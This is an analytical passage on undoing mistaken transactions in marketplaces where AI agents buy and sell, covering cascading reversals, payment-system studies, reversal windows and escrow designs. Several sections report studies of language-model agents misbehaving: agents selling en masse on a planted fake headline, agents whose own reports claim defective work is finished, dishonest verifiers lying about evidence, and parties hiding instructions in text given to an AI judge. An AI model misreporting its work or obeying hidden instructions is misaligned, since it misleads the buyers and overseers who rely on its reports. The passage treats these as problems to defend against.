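D would agree to cancel, but E has gained what D lost and has no reason to agree. When money is at stake, the outcome will usually depend on the official, and the rule sets no threshold to guide the decision. A trader in D's position cannot predict the result, just as traders on 6 May 2010 had to wait to learn which sales the US exchanges would cancel.

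B's resale to C depended on having the parts and not only on the price, so it is less clear that the Canadian rule would cover it. A hub could apply the same default anyway. C could then rely on its purchase, and the hub would not have to trace what C did next. B would have to replace the parts, which is fairly easy if they are standard and on sale elsewhere. If they were made to order, B might be unable to replace them, and the hub could only order B to compensate A.

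### Undoing the whole chain

Databases face a similar problem. A database transaction is a group of changes that must all succeed or all fail. The database commits a transaction that succeeds, making its changes permanent, and aborts one that fails, discarding its changes.

Suppose one transaction adds $12,000 to the valve supplier's balance. Before it commits, a second transaction reads the new balance and pays a steel merchant from it, and a third spends the money the merchant received. If the first transaction then fails, the second has spent money that never arrived, so the database has to abort the second and then the third, which engineers call a cascading abort.

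The usual remedy is to stop any transaction from reading a value until the transaction that wrote it has committed. The steel payment would have to wait, so a failure of the first transaction would affect nothing else. A weaker rule lets the second transaction read the balance at once but prevents it from committing before the first does. Failures can still cascade under this rule, but the database never has to undo a committed transaction.

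A hub could adopt either rule. Under the strict rule, B could not resell the parts until its purchase from A was final. If each sale took an hour to become final, five successive sales of a part would take at least five hours. Under the weaker rule, B could resell at once, but C's purchase would stay provisional until B's was final. Five sales made within a few minutes could all become final in just over an hour. The hub would have to tell C that its purchase was provisional, so that C could wait, offer less or buy elsewhere.

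The weaker rule suits fast trading better, but under it the whole chain may have to be cancelled. This is fair only if everyone in the chain knew the terms, and practical only while the parts are unused. A database can usually run an aborted transaction again and lose only computing time, but C cannot repeat its purchase at last hour's price. If C has already cut the parts to size, B will not want them back.

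A database can also record which values each transaction read. A hub would record payments and deliveries, but often not the reasons for them. If C's agent bought extra parts because it had seen the mistaken price of $60, the hub might have no record that the price led to the purchase.

Money is also hard to trace because the recipient might have been able to make a later purchase without it. Suppose the valve supplier had $30,000 before the mistaken $12,000 arrived, and then spent $10,000 on steel. It could have bought the steel anyway, so the hub doesn't need to reverse that sale. If the supplier had only $4,000 beforehand, it now has $6,000 left. The hub can take that back and record a debt for the other $6,000, again without reversing the steel sale. For money, a debt is usually a better remedy than reversing the later transactions, provided the supplier can eventually pay.

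### Changing the price

A hub can leave every sale in place and correct the price of the mistaken one. If the new price is P dollars, B's result is 100 × (90 − P) and A's loss is 100 × (100 − P). At $90, B breaks even and A loses $1,000. At $100, A loses nothing and B loses $1,000. B would lose the same amount if the hub cancelled the sale, but would also have to find replacement parts. In either case, the hub makes a single transfer from B to A and does not need to notify C.

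Some US trading firms asked for this remedy after the flash crash, but the London Metal Exchange rejected it in 2022 because the parties might never have agreed to the new price. This objection is weaker when the buyer has already resold, because B would probably have accepted any price well below $90. But the hub should not simply copy the resale price, because B could sell the parts to a friendly firm for $61 and claim that it had made almost nothing.

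A fixed formula would be harder to manipulate. The hub could announce in advance that it will move a mistaken price to 10% below the reference price, which would make the corrected price $90 here. A buyer that resold for less than $90 would lose money, but it could work out the risk before reselling.

Correcting the price works for a misplaced decimal point, but it doesn't help the manufacturer whose forty valves don't fit its machine. When an order is for the wrong item, the hub should cancel it if the goods haven't been used or resold, and otherwise arrange compensation. It should undo a whole chain of sales only when every sale in it is still provisional.

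### Undoing a failed bank's payments

Studies of payment systems provide some of the best evidence on whether undoing transactions spreads harm. In the 1980s, large US banks sent each other payments through CHIPS, a private network that carried about $622 billion a day in March 1988. The banks sent payment messages throughout the day but settled only at the end of it, when each paid or received a single net sum.

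Mengle (1988), in *Legal and Regulatory Reform in Electronic Payments*, explains that if a bank could not pay that sum, the CHIPS rules provided for an "unwind", which meant deleting every payment to and from the failed bank and recalculating the settlement without it. If the unwind did not work, the rules apparently allowed CHIPS to undo the entire day's payments as a last resort. By 1988 no bank had failed to settle, so neither procedure had been used.

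An unwind can harm a bank that had no problem of its own. Suppose bank X owes bank Y $100 million and Y owes bank Z $80 million. Y expects to receive a net $20 million. If X fails, the unwind deletes X's payment, and Y instead has to find $80 million by the end of the day. Y may also have already let its customers spend the $100 million.

In 1986, the economist David Humphrey used data from the US payment system to simulate how deleting a failed participant's payments could cause other banks to fail. *Estimating Settlement Risk and the Potential for Contagion in Canada's Automated Clearing* (Northcott, 2002) describes his method. Humphrey assumed that one large participant failed, deleted all its payments and recalculated what everyone else owed. He counted another bank as failed if its net position had worsened by at least as much as its capital and it now owed money overall. He then deleted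 that bank's payments too and repeated the process until no more banks failed.

In the example, Y's position worsens by $100 million, leaving it owing $80 million. If Y has $70 million in capital, it fails, and the unwind then takes $80 million from Z. If Y has $150 million, it survives and the chain ends.

In Humphrey's first simulation, 37.3% of the institutions failed after the initial failure, and Northcott considers this representative of Humphrey's results. But it is weak evidence of how far failures would spread in a real unwind. Humphrey ran only three simulations on two days of data, and he did not allow for banks recovering money from their customers or from the failed bank. He also gave little reason for comparing a one-day shortage of cash with a bank's capital, and a bank with little capital may still be able to borrow overnight. Mengle calls the exercise a worst-case scenario.

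Later studies found far less contagion. Northcott reports that Angelini, Maresca and Russo tested the Italian system in 1996 by simulating the failure of each participant in turn on 21 business days. When a major participant failed, only 0.3% of the others also failed. A Finnish study from the same year found a similarly small effect. Northcott also studied a Canadian system and concluded that it had little, if any, capacity to spread failures. Galos (2005) recalculated payments from TARGET, a large European system, as if the banks had settled them at the end of the day, and found that one bank's failure could have rather little effect on the solvency of the rest.

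Some participants pose a risk that the low averages don't show. On a typical day in the Italian study, 4% of the participants could have caused at least one further failure, and 20% could have done so on at least one of the 21 days. A hub's operator should therefore test the failure of its largest users one at a time, on both busy and quiet days, because it would learn little from testing the failure of an average user.

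The amount recovered also makes a large difference. Studies of unpaid loans between banks, which Northcott also reviews, found no further failures in the United States if lenders eventually recovered 95% of their money, and widespread failures in Germany only if they recovered less than 60%. Northcott found that the effect of an unwind in Canada similarly depends on whether banks let customers use incoming money before settlement, and whether they take it back afterwards. If Y had not let its customers use the $100 million before settlement, it could have cancelled the credit without having to recover the money from anyone.

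The damage from a cancellation also depends on how the parties are connected. Northcott cites theoretical work by Allen and Gale in which a loss does less damage when it spreads over many banks than when it falls on a few neighbours. For example, a $1,000 loss that one firm could not absorb might be manageable if ten firms each lost $100. A series of resales is close to the worst pattern, because B alone bears the cost of cancelling A's sale.

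Together, the studies suggest that a hub can cancel transactions without causing a chain of failures if its users have enough money to cover the effect. This condition may be hard for AI agents to meet. A bank has capital to absorb a day's losses, but a small firm's purchasing agent may have access only to the budget for that week's orders.

### When cancellation harms the winning side

In the opening example, suppose that B has only $400 in reserve. Before the cancellation, B could pay everyone. Afterwards, it owes $600 more than it has, so either A or C will not get everything it is owed. The hub has corrected A's mistake but bankrupted B, which did nothing to cause the mistake.

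Heilbron warns of this danger. He thinks the winning firms avoided default after the nickel cancellation because they were mostly speculating and lost only profits. A firm that had been offsetting another risk would still have had the loss on its other trade.

Suppose a dealer buys 100 parts outside the hub during a shortage at $150 each and immediately sells them through the hub at $152. The dealer makes $200 and is no longer exposed to price changes. Then the hub decides that the shortage was an emergency and cancels every sale above $130, and the price falls back to $100. The dealer now owns parts that cost $15,000 and are worth $10,000, so it has lost $5,000 despite trading cautiously. A speculator that had sold parts it did not yet own would have lost only its expected profit.

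Before a mass cancellation, the hub should therefore calculate what each participant would owe afterwards and check whether it could pay. In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange estimated how many members would default if the nickel trades stood. A similar estimate for the firms that would lose from cancellation would have made the comparison more complete. Heilbron says his argument leads to a harder question, which did not arise in the nickel episode, about what an exchange should do when cancellation only changes which firms default. No rule in the Canadian or US markets covers this case, and a hub might do better to let the trades stand and give the weaker side more time to pay.

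### When a cascade dies out

A simple model shows how quickly a hub has to act. Suppose other agents respond to each mistaken transaction by making R more in the next round. The hub stops a share p of these before anyone reacts to them, so an average of R × (1 − p) get through. The cascade grows if this number is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1 because each round is smaller than the last.

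With R = 3, the hub has to stop more than two thirds of the mistakes. If it stops none, one mistake leads to 3 more, then 9, 27, 81 and 243, so after these five rounds there are 364 transactions to undo, including the first. The table gives the average for other values of p.

| Share stopped (p) | New mistakes per mistake | Total after five further rounds | Total if the cascade continues |
|---|---|---|---|
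| 0% | 3.0 | 364 | Grows without limit |
| 50% | 1.5 | About 21 | Grows without limit |
| 60% | 1.2 | About 10 | Grows without limit |
| 70% | 0.9 | About 5 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.6 | About 2 | 2.5 |

Stopping 60% instead of none makes the cascade much smaller over the first five rounds, though it still grows. Delay matters just as much. If the hub stops nothing and discovers the problem after ten rounds instead of five, it has 88,573 transactions to undo. Agents that respond within two seconds would complete ten rounds in 20 seconds, too fast for a person to intervene. Automatic checks are therefore the main way to stop mistakes before others react, and reversal is for the few they miss.

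The model assumes that R and p stay the same in every round, that the supply of agents never runs out, and that the hub's success with one mistake is independent of its success with the next. It also treats every mistake as equally serious, although an order for a box of pens is much easier to undo than one for a $12,000 valve. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured R for agents trading through a hub.

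Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. Agents that use the same model and read the same news may all make the same mistake at once. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three language models a fake headline about a share they held, and all three sold their whole position. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. The agents' orders all arrived in the same decision cycle, so there was no second round to wait for. If one false headline sets off 400 sales, the hub would have to stop more than 99.75% of them to keep the cascade from growing.

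Shared models also make the average of p misleading. Suppose a check detects a certain fault on 80% of occasions and then blocks every order it affects, but misses the fault on the other 20% and blocks none. On average it stops 80% of mistakes, and the table gives a total of about two mistakes for that rate. The actual total would be one mistake on 80% of occasions and 364 on the other 20%, an average of about 74.

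Wang and Saxena also tested ways to stop the crashes. A trading pause modelled on the one US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 runs with the fake headline. Two other controls removed the effect: an automatic freeze that did not wait for the language model to respond, and fixed limits on losses that the model could not override. Because the market was simulated, the exact number of agents needed for a crash is not a reliable guide to real markets. But the result supports putting limits outside the agents, so that they cannot switch them off through the same faulty reasoning.

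### When agents react to the reversal

In practice, agents may respond to a reversal, which the model so far doesn't account for. B's agent has to buy replacement parts, which may raise the price for others. C's agent may see the cancellation notice and cancel its own orders from B, in case B can't deliver. Other sellers may demand payment in advance.

Suppose each reversal forces the hub to undo q further transactions on average. If q is 0.5, the original 364 reversals lead to 182 more, then 91, and so on, for a total of 728. If q is 1 or more, the cascade never ends, even if the hub stopped every original mistake.

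Agents whose responses reinforce each other can make a crash much worse. In another of Wang and Saxena's simulations, this one without a planted headline, 400 agents used a model that sold when prices fell. They deepened a crash on the scale of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. A large batch of reversals could trigger the same selling if it pushed prices down or made the market look unsafe.

Holding back payments can be as damaging as selling. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, modelled a cyber disruption at one major US bank and found that it would affect 38% of the payment network on average. That figure is not comparable with Humphrey's 37.3%, because a bank can be affected without failing. If other banks responded to the uncertainty by hoarding cash, their hoarding would cause most of the harm, and the missed payments could exceed two and a half times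 the country's daily economic output.

A hub can lower q by telling participants exactly which transactions it is undoing and which are safe. A vague warning that "some purchases may be cancelled" would give every agent a reason to stop paying. Processing the reversals as one batch and publishing the final balances would also help, because agents would not react to each step. If A owes B $6,000 and B owes someone else $5,500 in the same batch, B only needs to receive the net $500.

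The hub could also pause new orders for the affected goods while it does this. A short pause would prevent agents from trading on half-corrected records, though it would delay buyers who had nothing to do with the mistake.

### Transactions outside the hub

B might have resold the parts to C by email and been paid through an ordinary bank. The hub would have a record only of the sale from A to B, so cancelling it would look harmless. The hub could ask B whether it still had the parts, but B would have a reason to say falsely that it had resold them if that let it keep its gain. The hub would need an invoice or delivery record to confirm a resale, and it would still have no power over C.

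Prices on a hub can also affect deals made outside it, as Heilbron notes of private nickel contracts linked to the exchange's price. If a hub became the main market for a component, cancelling trades there could change how much firms unknown to the hub's operator owe each other.

Better analysis of the hub's own records cannot solve this problem. The November 2026 study *TrustBound* includes a small simulation in which one payment bypasses the payment service. Agents spent 300 cents with that payment and 200 without it. The service's payment records were identical in both runs, so no check of those records could have told the runs apart. Signed reports do not help either, because a signature proves who wrote a report but not that the report is complete.

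The only full solution is to make every payment pass through the hub, which is possible for money in accounts the hub controls but not for a firm that also has a bank account. A more modest rule would protect only the transactions that participants register. If B registered its resale to C, the hub would take it into account before cancelling A's sale. If B did not register it, B would bear any resulting loss. This gives firms a reason to register their resales, but C may suffer if B does not.

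### Payments already on their way

A hub must also determine when the list of transactions to undo is complete, because payments an agent submitted before it was paused, such as the travel business's $200 hotel payment, may still be in a queue.

*TrustBound* sets out a procedure for closing the list, with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The payment service must record each payment before giving anyone the authority to carry it out. To stop an agent, the service closes the list, after which the service can't accept new payments or grant new authority. The list then contains every payment that has happened or could still happen. The service waits until each one has either gone through or permanently lost its authority, and after that no more money can move.

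Even then, the service may not know which payments went through. If the reply about the hotel's $200 was lost, the service needs a truthful answer from the payment provider before it can complete the account.

The study tested a version of the service against a simulated provider in 864 cases, which varied the order of events and included lost replies and restarts. The service reached a complete account in 768 cases and correctly left the other 96 open because a payment could still happen. Other tests showed that the service must ask the provider for fresh information. Client programs that prompted it to do so resolved six out of eight cases, while those that kept retrying or only checked the service's stored status resolved none of their cases.

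Early tests also exposed a fault that could easily recur in a busy hub. One process queried the provider about a payment, then paused before recording the answer. A second process queried later, received the answer that the payment had finished, and recorded it. The first process then resumed and submitted its outdated answer. The service treated the two answers as a conflict and could never close the account. The developers fixed this by making each process finish its query and update the record before another could start. As a result, one slow answer from a provider delays all the other processes.

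The guarantee holds only if the provider tells the truth and no payment bypasses the service. The proof also covers only one complete payment per entry, so it doesn't cover refunds or part-payments. A hub would have to add each reversal to the list as a new transaction with its own record and confirmation.

Some payments may stay unresolved indefinitely. The service in *TrustBound* keeps money reserved in this situation. If an agent has claimed $300 of a $500 travel budget, stopping the agent does not free the $300, because some of it may already be spent. A hub could do the same with the buyer's funds while it reverses the payments it is sure about. The hotel's $200 would stay reserved until the provider confirmed either that the payment had gone through or that it never could.

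## Choosing how long a transaction stays reversible

A longer reversal window gives people more time to notice mistakes but makes honest sellers wait longer, so a hub has to decide how long a wait is worthwhile.

### What a recipient can do with final money

Until the manufacturer's payment is final, a cautious supplier would either keep the valves or ship them knowing it might lose both the valves and the money. It would not spend the $12,000 on steel, and its bank would take a risk by letting it withdraw the money. A firm that receives $50,000 a day has $100,000 it cannot safely spend if payments stay reversible for two days, and $1.5 million if they stay reversible for 30.

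Payment law protects finality largely because of bankruptcies. In some European countries, a bankruptcy used to take effect from the start of the day the court declared it. Suppose a bank paid out $10 million at 10 a.m. and a court declared it bankrupt at 3 p.m. The bank's creditors could reclaim the payment, even if the recipient had paid the money on to someone else at 11 a.m.

*Directive 98/26/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), usually called the Settlement Finality Directive, removed this danger for the payment and securities systems it covers. Bankruptcy proceedings no longer have retroactive effects on a participant's obligations in the system. Transfers that entered the system before the proceedings began remain binding, and no law on setting aside earlier transactions may undo the netting. Each system's rules define the moment from which neither a participant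 nor an outsider can revoke a transfer. The Directive therefore allows a reversal window, provided it has a definite end.

A transfer can be final even if the recipient has no right to keep the money. After a fraud or a technical error, the payer can still claim it back under the Directive, as long as the claim does not revoke the original transfer or undo the netting. The law therefore prevents a late cancellation but allows a later reversal, which does not affect anyone the recipient has paid in the meantime.

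A hub for AI agents would get this protection only if a national government designated it. A designated system normally needs at least three participants, and those participants are banks, investment firms, payment companies and similar institutions, so the manufacturer and the supplier would not qualify. Without the protection, a bankruptcy court might undo a payment that the hub had marked as final.

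In 2012, committees of central banks and securities regulators published international standards for financial market infrastructures. Principle 8 requires clear and certain final settlement by the end of the day on which a payment is due, or sooner where necessary. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012), which closely follow that principle, define final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional" transfer of an asset, or the discharge of an obligation under the contract. Delaying final settlement overnight exposes participants to one another's failure and may leave them short of cash.

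A hub could offer a long reversal window and still meet this standard by separating the payment from any refund. The payment would be final the same day, and the supplier would owe a refund if the buyer made a valid claim within, say, 30 days.

### How long existing systems allow

Many AI agents pay through x402, a protocol for buying web services with stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. In *Exact*, the simplest version of x402, the seller advertises a price and the buyer's agent signs for that amount. The table compares these payments with older systems.

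| Transaction | Time for undoing it | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| EU instant bank transfer | None once the money arrives, which takes up to 10 seconds | The payer's bank can request the money, but the recipient normally has to agree |
| Card payment | Usually up to 120 days if goods do not arrive or differ from their description | The buyer's bank starts a chargeback |
| US share trade at a mistaken price, under the 2010 rules | 30 minutes to request a review | An exchange officer applies published thresholds |
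| x402 payment in the basic version | None once executed | The seller sends a new payment |

The differences partly reflect how quickly people notice errors. A broker can see a wrong share price in seconds, and waiting is expensive because the market keeps moving. A shopper may need weeks to learn that a parcel is not coming. Depending on the dispute, the 120 days can start from the expected delivery date instead of the purchase date.

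Coinbase, which developed x402, describes the protocol's basic payments as irreversible and leaves refunds to the seller. The money goes straight to the seller's address, so Coinbase never holds any that it could return. MPP, another payment protocol for agents, works similarly. According to its *Refunds*, MPP has no refund procedure of its own, and for a simple charge the seller sends the money back directly. Leaving refunds to the seller is reasonable for a one-cent request, but it would make the manufacturer dependent on the supplier's goodwill.

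An escrow can add a reversal window to an irreversible payment method by holding the money before the seller gets it. Fortytwo's *x402escrow concepts* describes an escrow whose administrator can set a deadline between five minutes and 24 hours. If nobody has released the money by then, anyone can trigger a refund, which can only go to the original buyer. A change to the deadline applies only to new payments. A hub should copy this rule, because otherwise it could shorten a buyer's window after the buyer had paid.

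### Calculating the best window

The hub has to balance the losses a longer window can prevent against the cost of delay. Suppose an error costs $500 and occurs in 1% of transactions, so the expected loss without a window is $5 per transaction. Suppose also that someone notices an error after two hours on average, and that each hour of delay costs $0.10 on every transaction, including those without errors.

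Suppose also that detection times follow an exponential distribution, which means that an undetected error is as likely to come to light in the next hour as it was in the first. The chance that an error is still undetected after T hours is then e^(−T/2), and the cost per transaction is

5 × e^(−T/2) + 0.10 × T.

The first part is the loss from errors found too late, and the second is the cost of waiting. Lengthening the window reduces the first part by 2.5 × e^(−T/2) dollars an hour and increases the second by $0.10 an hour. The total is lowest where these rates are equal, at T = 2 × ln(25), or about 6.4 hours.

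| Window | Loss from late errors | Cost of delay | Total per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $0.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 hours | $1.84 | $0.20 | $2.04 |
| 6.4 hours | $0.20 | $0.64 | $0.84 |
| 24 hours | Almost nothing | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| 30 days | Almost nothing | $72.00 | $72.00 |

At 6.4 hours the hub catches 96% of errors in time. Waiting to catch the rest would cost more than they do.

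More generally, if m is the average detection time in hours, c the hourly cost of delay and L the expected loss per transaction, the best window is m × ln(L ÷ (c × m)). If c × m is at least as large as L, the hub should have no window. In the next table, L stays at $5 while m and c vary.

| Average detection time | Cost of delay per hour | Best window | Total per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | $0.10 | 37 minutes | $0.07 |
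| 30 minutes | $0.10 | 2.3 hours | $0.28 |
| 2 hours | $0.10 | 6.4 hours | $0.84 |
| 24 hours | $0.10 | 17.6 hours | $4.16 |
| 2 hours | $0.01 | 11.0 hours | $0.13 |
| 2 hours | $1.00 | 1.8 hours | $3.83 |

Faster detection lets the hub catch more errors and shortens the wait for honest sellers. If delay costs $0.10 an hour, slower detection calls for a longer window only until detection takes about 18.4 hours on average, when the best window reaches its maximum of about 18.4 hours. Beyond that, the best window gets shorter because each extra hour catches too few errors to justify the wait, and at an average of 50 hours the window is not worth having.

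The hub would have to estimate these numbers from its own records. Interest is a starting point for estimating the cost of delay. At 8% a year, holding back $12,000 costs about 11 cents an hour, and holding back $500 costs less than half a cent. Idle goods and missed deals could add much more. The calculation also leaves out the cost of reversals. If restocking and redelivery cost $200 each time, a reversal saves only $300 of the $500, and the best window falls to 5.4 hours.

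The exponential assumption fits the valve order poorly. The manufacturer will probably notice the wrong thread when the valves arrive, perhaps three days later, so a window of 6.4 hours would be useless. Holding the payment for 72 hours would cost $7.20, more than the $5 expected loss. But if the supplier received the money immediately and only had to remain able to refund it, the window might cost $0.01 an hour, or $0.72 in total. For physical goods, a hub could therefore hold the money briefly, to catch errors that software can find, and then allow a longer refund period that starts on delivery.

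### Provisional settlement in RAILS

*RAILS*, the June 2026 proposal whose four conditions for finality appeared earlier, makes riskier transactions wait longer before they settle. It scores each transaction on the agent's authority, the money at stake, the clarity of the instructions, how hard the action is to undo, the agent's record and the sensitivity of the field. A low-risk transaction gets one automated check and settles instantly. At higher scores, *RAILS* adds an appeal period, then an escrow, and finally a human arbiter with a long wait. The operator has to choose the scores that separate these levels.

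One of its worked examples is very close to the valve order. A user wants a 100-watt laptop charger for no more than $60. The agent buys a 65-watt model for $45 from an approved shop, which ships exactly what the agent ordered. RAILS would handle the purchase as follows:

1. Before the purchase, the user's requirements go into a signed record, along with the minimum quality of evidence needed to release the payment.
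2. After the purchase, RAILS collects the shop's receipt, an independent specification of the product and the agent's own report that all is well.
3. Separate programs check the agent's authority, the receipt and the wattage. A language model also judges the purchase, and it believes the agent's report.
4. RAILS gives the language model's verdict no weight because it relied on the agent's unsupported word, which is below the minimum quality.
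5. The wattage check fails, so RAILS instructs the payment network to stop the payment from becoming final or to begin a reversal.
6. Either side can appeal with new evidence. An appeal sends the case back to the checks, and RAILS must issue a new decision before anything becomes final.

RAILS could catch the valve error in the same way if the manufacturer put the valve's thread in the signed record. But if the purchasing agent wrote the record itself and entered the wrong thread, every check would pass. The proposal acknowledges this limit.

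Part of a payment can be released before the appeal period ends. In another example, a coding agent fixes a fault for a $1,500 fee but adds a software package that its instructions prohibited. RAILS releases $1,300, withholds $200 to cover removing the package, and holds the agent's $500 deposit until a 24-hour appeal period ends. If the appeal succeeds, the system that paid the $1,300 must still be able to reverse that payment.

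That condition rules out some payment methods that agents use. RAILS treats x402 payments as reversible during the appeal period, but Coinbase's description of x402 contradicts this. A hub would have to hold the money in escrow and send the x402 payment only after the decision became final.

A dispute can also end without a decision if the checks disagree and neither an appeal nor a human arbiter resolves the conflict. A hub would need a default for this outcome, such as returning the money to the buyer after ten days. Whichever side the default favours has a reason to keep the dispute unresolved.

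### AI models as judges of disputes

RAILS limits the influence of language models because they are unreliable at judging an agent's work when they have only the agent's own report. To test this, its developers wrote 180 artificial cases in which an agent reported that it had finished a job, and gave them to nine models available in June 2026. Some cases came in pairs with the same task and wording, but one job was sound and the other had a hidden defect. No model approved the sound jobs in these pairs more often than the defective ones.

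When the only evidence was the agent's report, the models approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. Two Google models tested in the same week approved 43.3% and 96.7% of it. The four models that approved no defective work also approved only 42% to 50% of the legitimate work, so they seem to have been more suspicious rather than better at finding defects. When the evidence included a reliable log of failed tests, all nine models rejected the defective work.

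RAILS approved none of the defective work because its rules prevent it from settling when the evidence is below a minimum quality. When evidence was thin, a fixed high minimum blocked every transaction. In a separate simulation, setting the minimum according to the money at stake let 40.7% of transactions through. In about 1.23 million simulated events under attack, RAILS never released a payment on evidence below the minimum. The software therefore follows its rule, but the rule can't guarantee a correct decision. These tests concerned evidence, so they don't help in choosing how long an appeal period should last.

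A dishonest verifier is harder to deal with because it can lie about which evidence it used. In the simulations, auditors always caught such verifiers eventually, but the median time was 547 rounds of auditing when they checked 2% of cases and 46 rounds when they checked 40%. A 24-hour appeal period could end long before anyone caught the verifier. A hub would need a way to compensate people for wrong decisions that had already become final.

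The parties also want to influence the judge. An answer's length or position can bias a language model's judgment, and a party can hide instructions in the text it submits. A hub should therefore base decisions on records that neither side wrote, such as a delivery scan or a manufacturer's specification, and use a language model mainly to find the relevant records and explain them to a person.

Public ratings are easy to fake, so a good rating is a weak reason to shorten an agent's reversal window. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a public system for identifying and rating agents on blockchains. On the three blockchains it examined, between 59% and 91% of reviewers appeared to belong to coordinated groups of fake accounts. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was less than six cents. A hub's own record of completed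 and disputed transactions would be safer, although an agent could still build a good record with small orders before placing a large fraudulent one.

### Escrow for refundable purchases

Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, propose an escrow for purchases that buyers often cancel, such as hotel rooms, flights and physical goods. It relies on the seller's existing booking or order system. If an agent wants a $400 hotel room, the steps are:

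1. The hotel's system reserves the room for a limited time, and the agent receives a signed offer with the price, the deadlines and the refund terms.
2. The agent signs an authorisation, and $400 in stablecoins moves into the escrow.
3. The protocol's software confirms the booking with the hotel and signs a receipt.
4. The operator, which runs the protocol, submits the receipt. The escrow then pays the hotel, minus a fee. This step is called "capture".
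5. If the hotel cannot confirm the booking, the operator returns the $400. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can reclaim the money after the escrow's deadline.
6. If the guest cancels after capture, the hotel's system calculates the refund under its own rules, and the operator carries it out.

Three deadlines prevent the hotel from confirming a room that the buyer could still get for free. Let t_i be the last moment to confirm the booking, t_h the moment when the buyer can reclaim the money, and t_e the end of the hotel's reservation. The protocol requires

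t_i + M < t_h ≤ t_e − δ,

where δ allows for differences between clocks and M is the longest time that capture should take. In the planned first version, δ is 30 seconds and M is under five minutes.

Suppose the hotel holds the room until 6 p.m. The buyer could reclaim the money from 5:59 onward, so with an M of five minutes the last confirmation must come before 5:54. At 5:57 the hotel is still holding the room, but the software has to refuse to confirm it because the payment might arrive after the buyer has reclaimed the money. If the operator confirms in time but takes too long to submit the receipt, the guest could end up with both the room and the $400, and the operator would then owe the hotel the price.

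A transaction can still be reversed after capture. The buyer can challenge a confirmed booking or a shipped order for about 24 hours, and an on-site service or custom order for about 72 hours. Refunds remain possible for 30 days, or for the seller's own cancellation period if that is longer. After that, the escrow rejects any refund, although the buyer may still have a legal claim.

This is close to the arrangement suggested by the calculation, since the seller gets the money early but may have to return some of it later. The operator needs some assurance that the seller will still have that money. The operator can keep part of each payment in a reserve, delay the seller's withdrawals and limit the total that the seller might have to refund. The limit has to include offers that buyers have not yet accepted. Otherwise, a seller with $90,000 of a $100,000 limit in use could send out a hundred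 $1,000 offers at once and, if buyers accepted them all, might have to refund as much as $190,000.

The protocol would suit the valve order if the supplier accepted returns of unused valves within 30 days. Nobody would have to prove whose mistake it was, because the refund would follow the supplier's policy. If the supplier cut the valves to order, its policy might allow no refund, and the escrow could not change that.

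The signed receipt shows only that the operator's software reported a booking or shipment at a certain time, not that the hotel made the booking or that the parcel left the warehouse. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge this and that buyers must trust the operator. Their draft of 31 August 2026 contains no measurements. They plan to run thousands of test purchases with deliberate faults, such as a crash just before capture, starting with one seller, one type of purchase and one currency.

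The escrow can hold and return money but does not check whether the agent bought the right thing. RAILS could complement the escrow because it makes that check but depends on someone else to hold the money. A hub could require a specification check before capture and then let the seller's refund terms apply.

### When a platform breaks its own promise

A published window has little value if the hub ignores it when a large error occurs. In April 2017, Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, reversed trades that its own terms described as irreversible (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020).

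Quoine supplied most of the standing offers on its exchange, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which stopped placing new offers. By 19 April few offers were left in the market for trading ether against bitcoin. Quoine's system wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

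The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, normally worth around 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Nobody on either side had approved each trade individually.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, with strong encouragement from one of the two customers. B2C2 sued. Quoine pointed to a risk notice on its website, under which it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value". By a majority, the court held that Quoine had broken its contract, because nothing in the contract gave it the right to cancel the trades and the customers' mistake did not invalidate them.

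Even so, the trial judge refused to order Quoine to restore the trades, because bitcoin's price had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. The judge left the amount of damages for a later stage. Quoine's contractual promise that trades were final gave B2C2 a claim for money but did not stop Quoine from reversing them.

The judges disagreed about what counts as a mistake when software makes the deal. The majority asked what the programmer of B2C2's software had known from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the mistake would have mattered if he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the offer, and had tried to take advantage of it. The trial judge had accepted that he chose the price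 to keep the software running and did not expect anyone to trade at it.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have allowed a court to set aside a contract if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen a fundamental error. His test is closer to the US rules on clearly erroneous trades and would be easier to apply to AI agents. B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, which the majority considered significant. The developer of an agent based on a language model may have no idea what price it will offer, so asking what the developer knew may reveal little.

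Quoine might have won if it had put a cancellation rule in the contract, as the London Metal Exchange had. A hub could, for example, reserve the right to cancel within 24 hours any trade at more than ten times the reference price. A 6.4-hour window might have been too short for Quoine, which did not discover the trades until the next day. Software could also have blocked the trades beforehand, because the price was 250 times the normal one.

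### Reversing transactions on a blockchain

No single company can change a completed blockchain transaction, because many independent computers keep copies of the ledger. This makes the transaction seem more final, but the people who run those computers can agree to adopt new software that changes it.

Ethereum's users did this in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund run by smart contracts on Ethereum, and under its terms the code took priority over any description of it. On 17 June, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into a separate account. The fund's code blocked withdrawals from such accounts for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to debate what to do.

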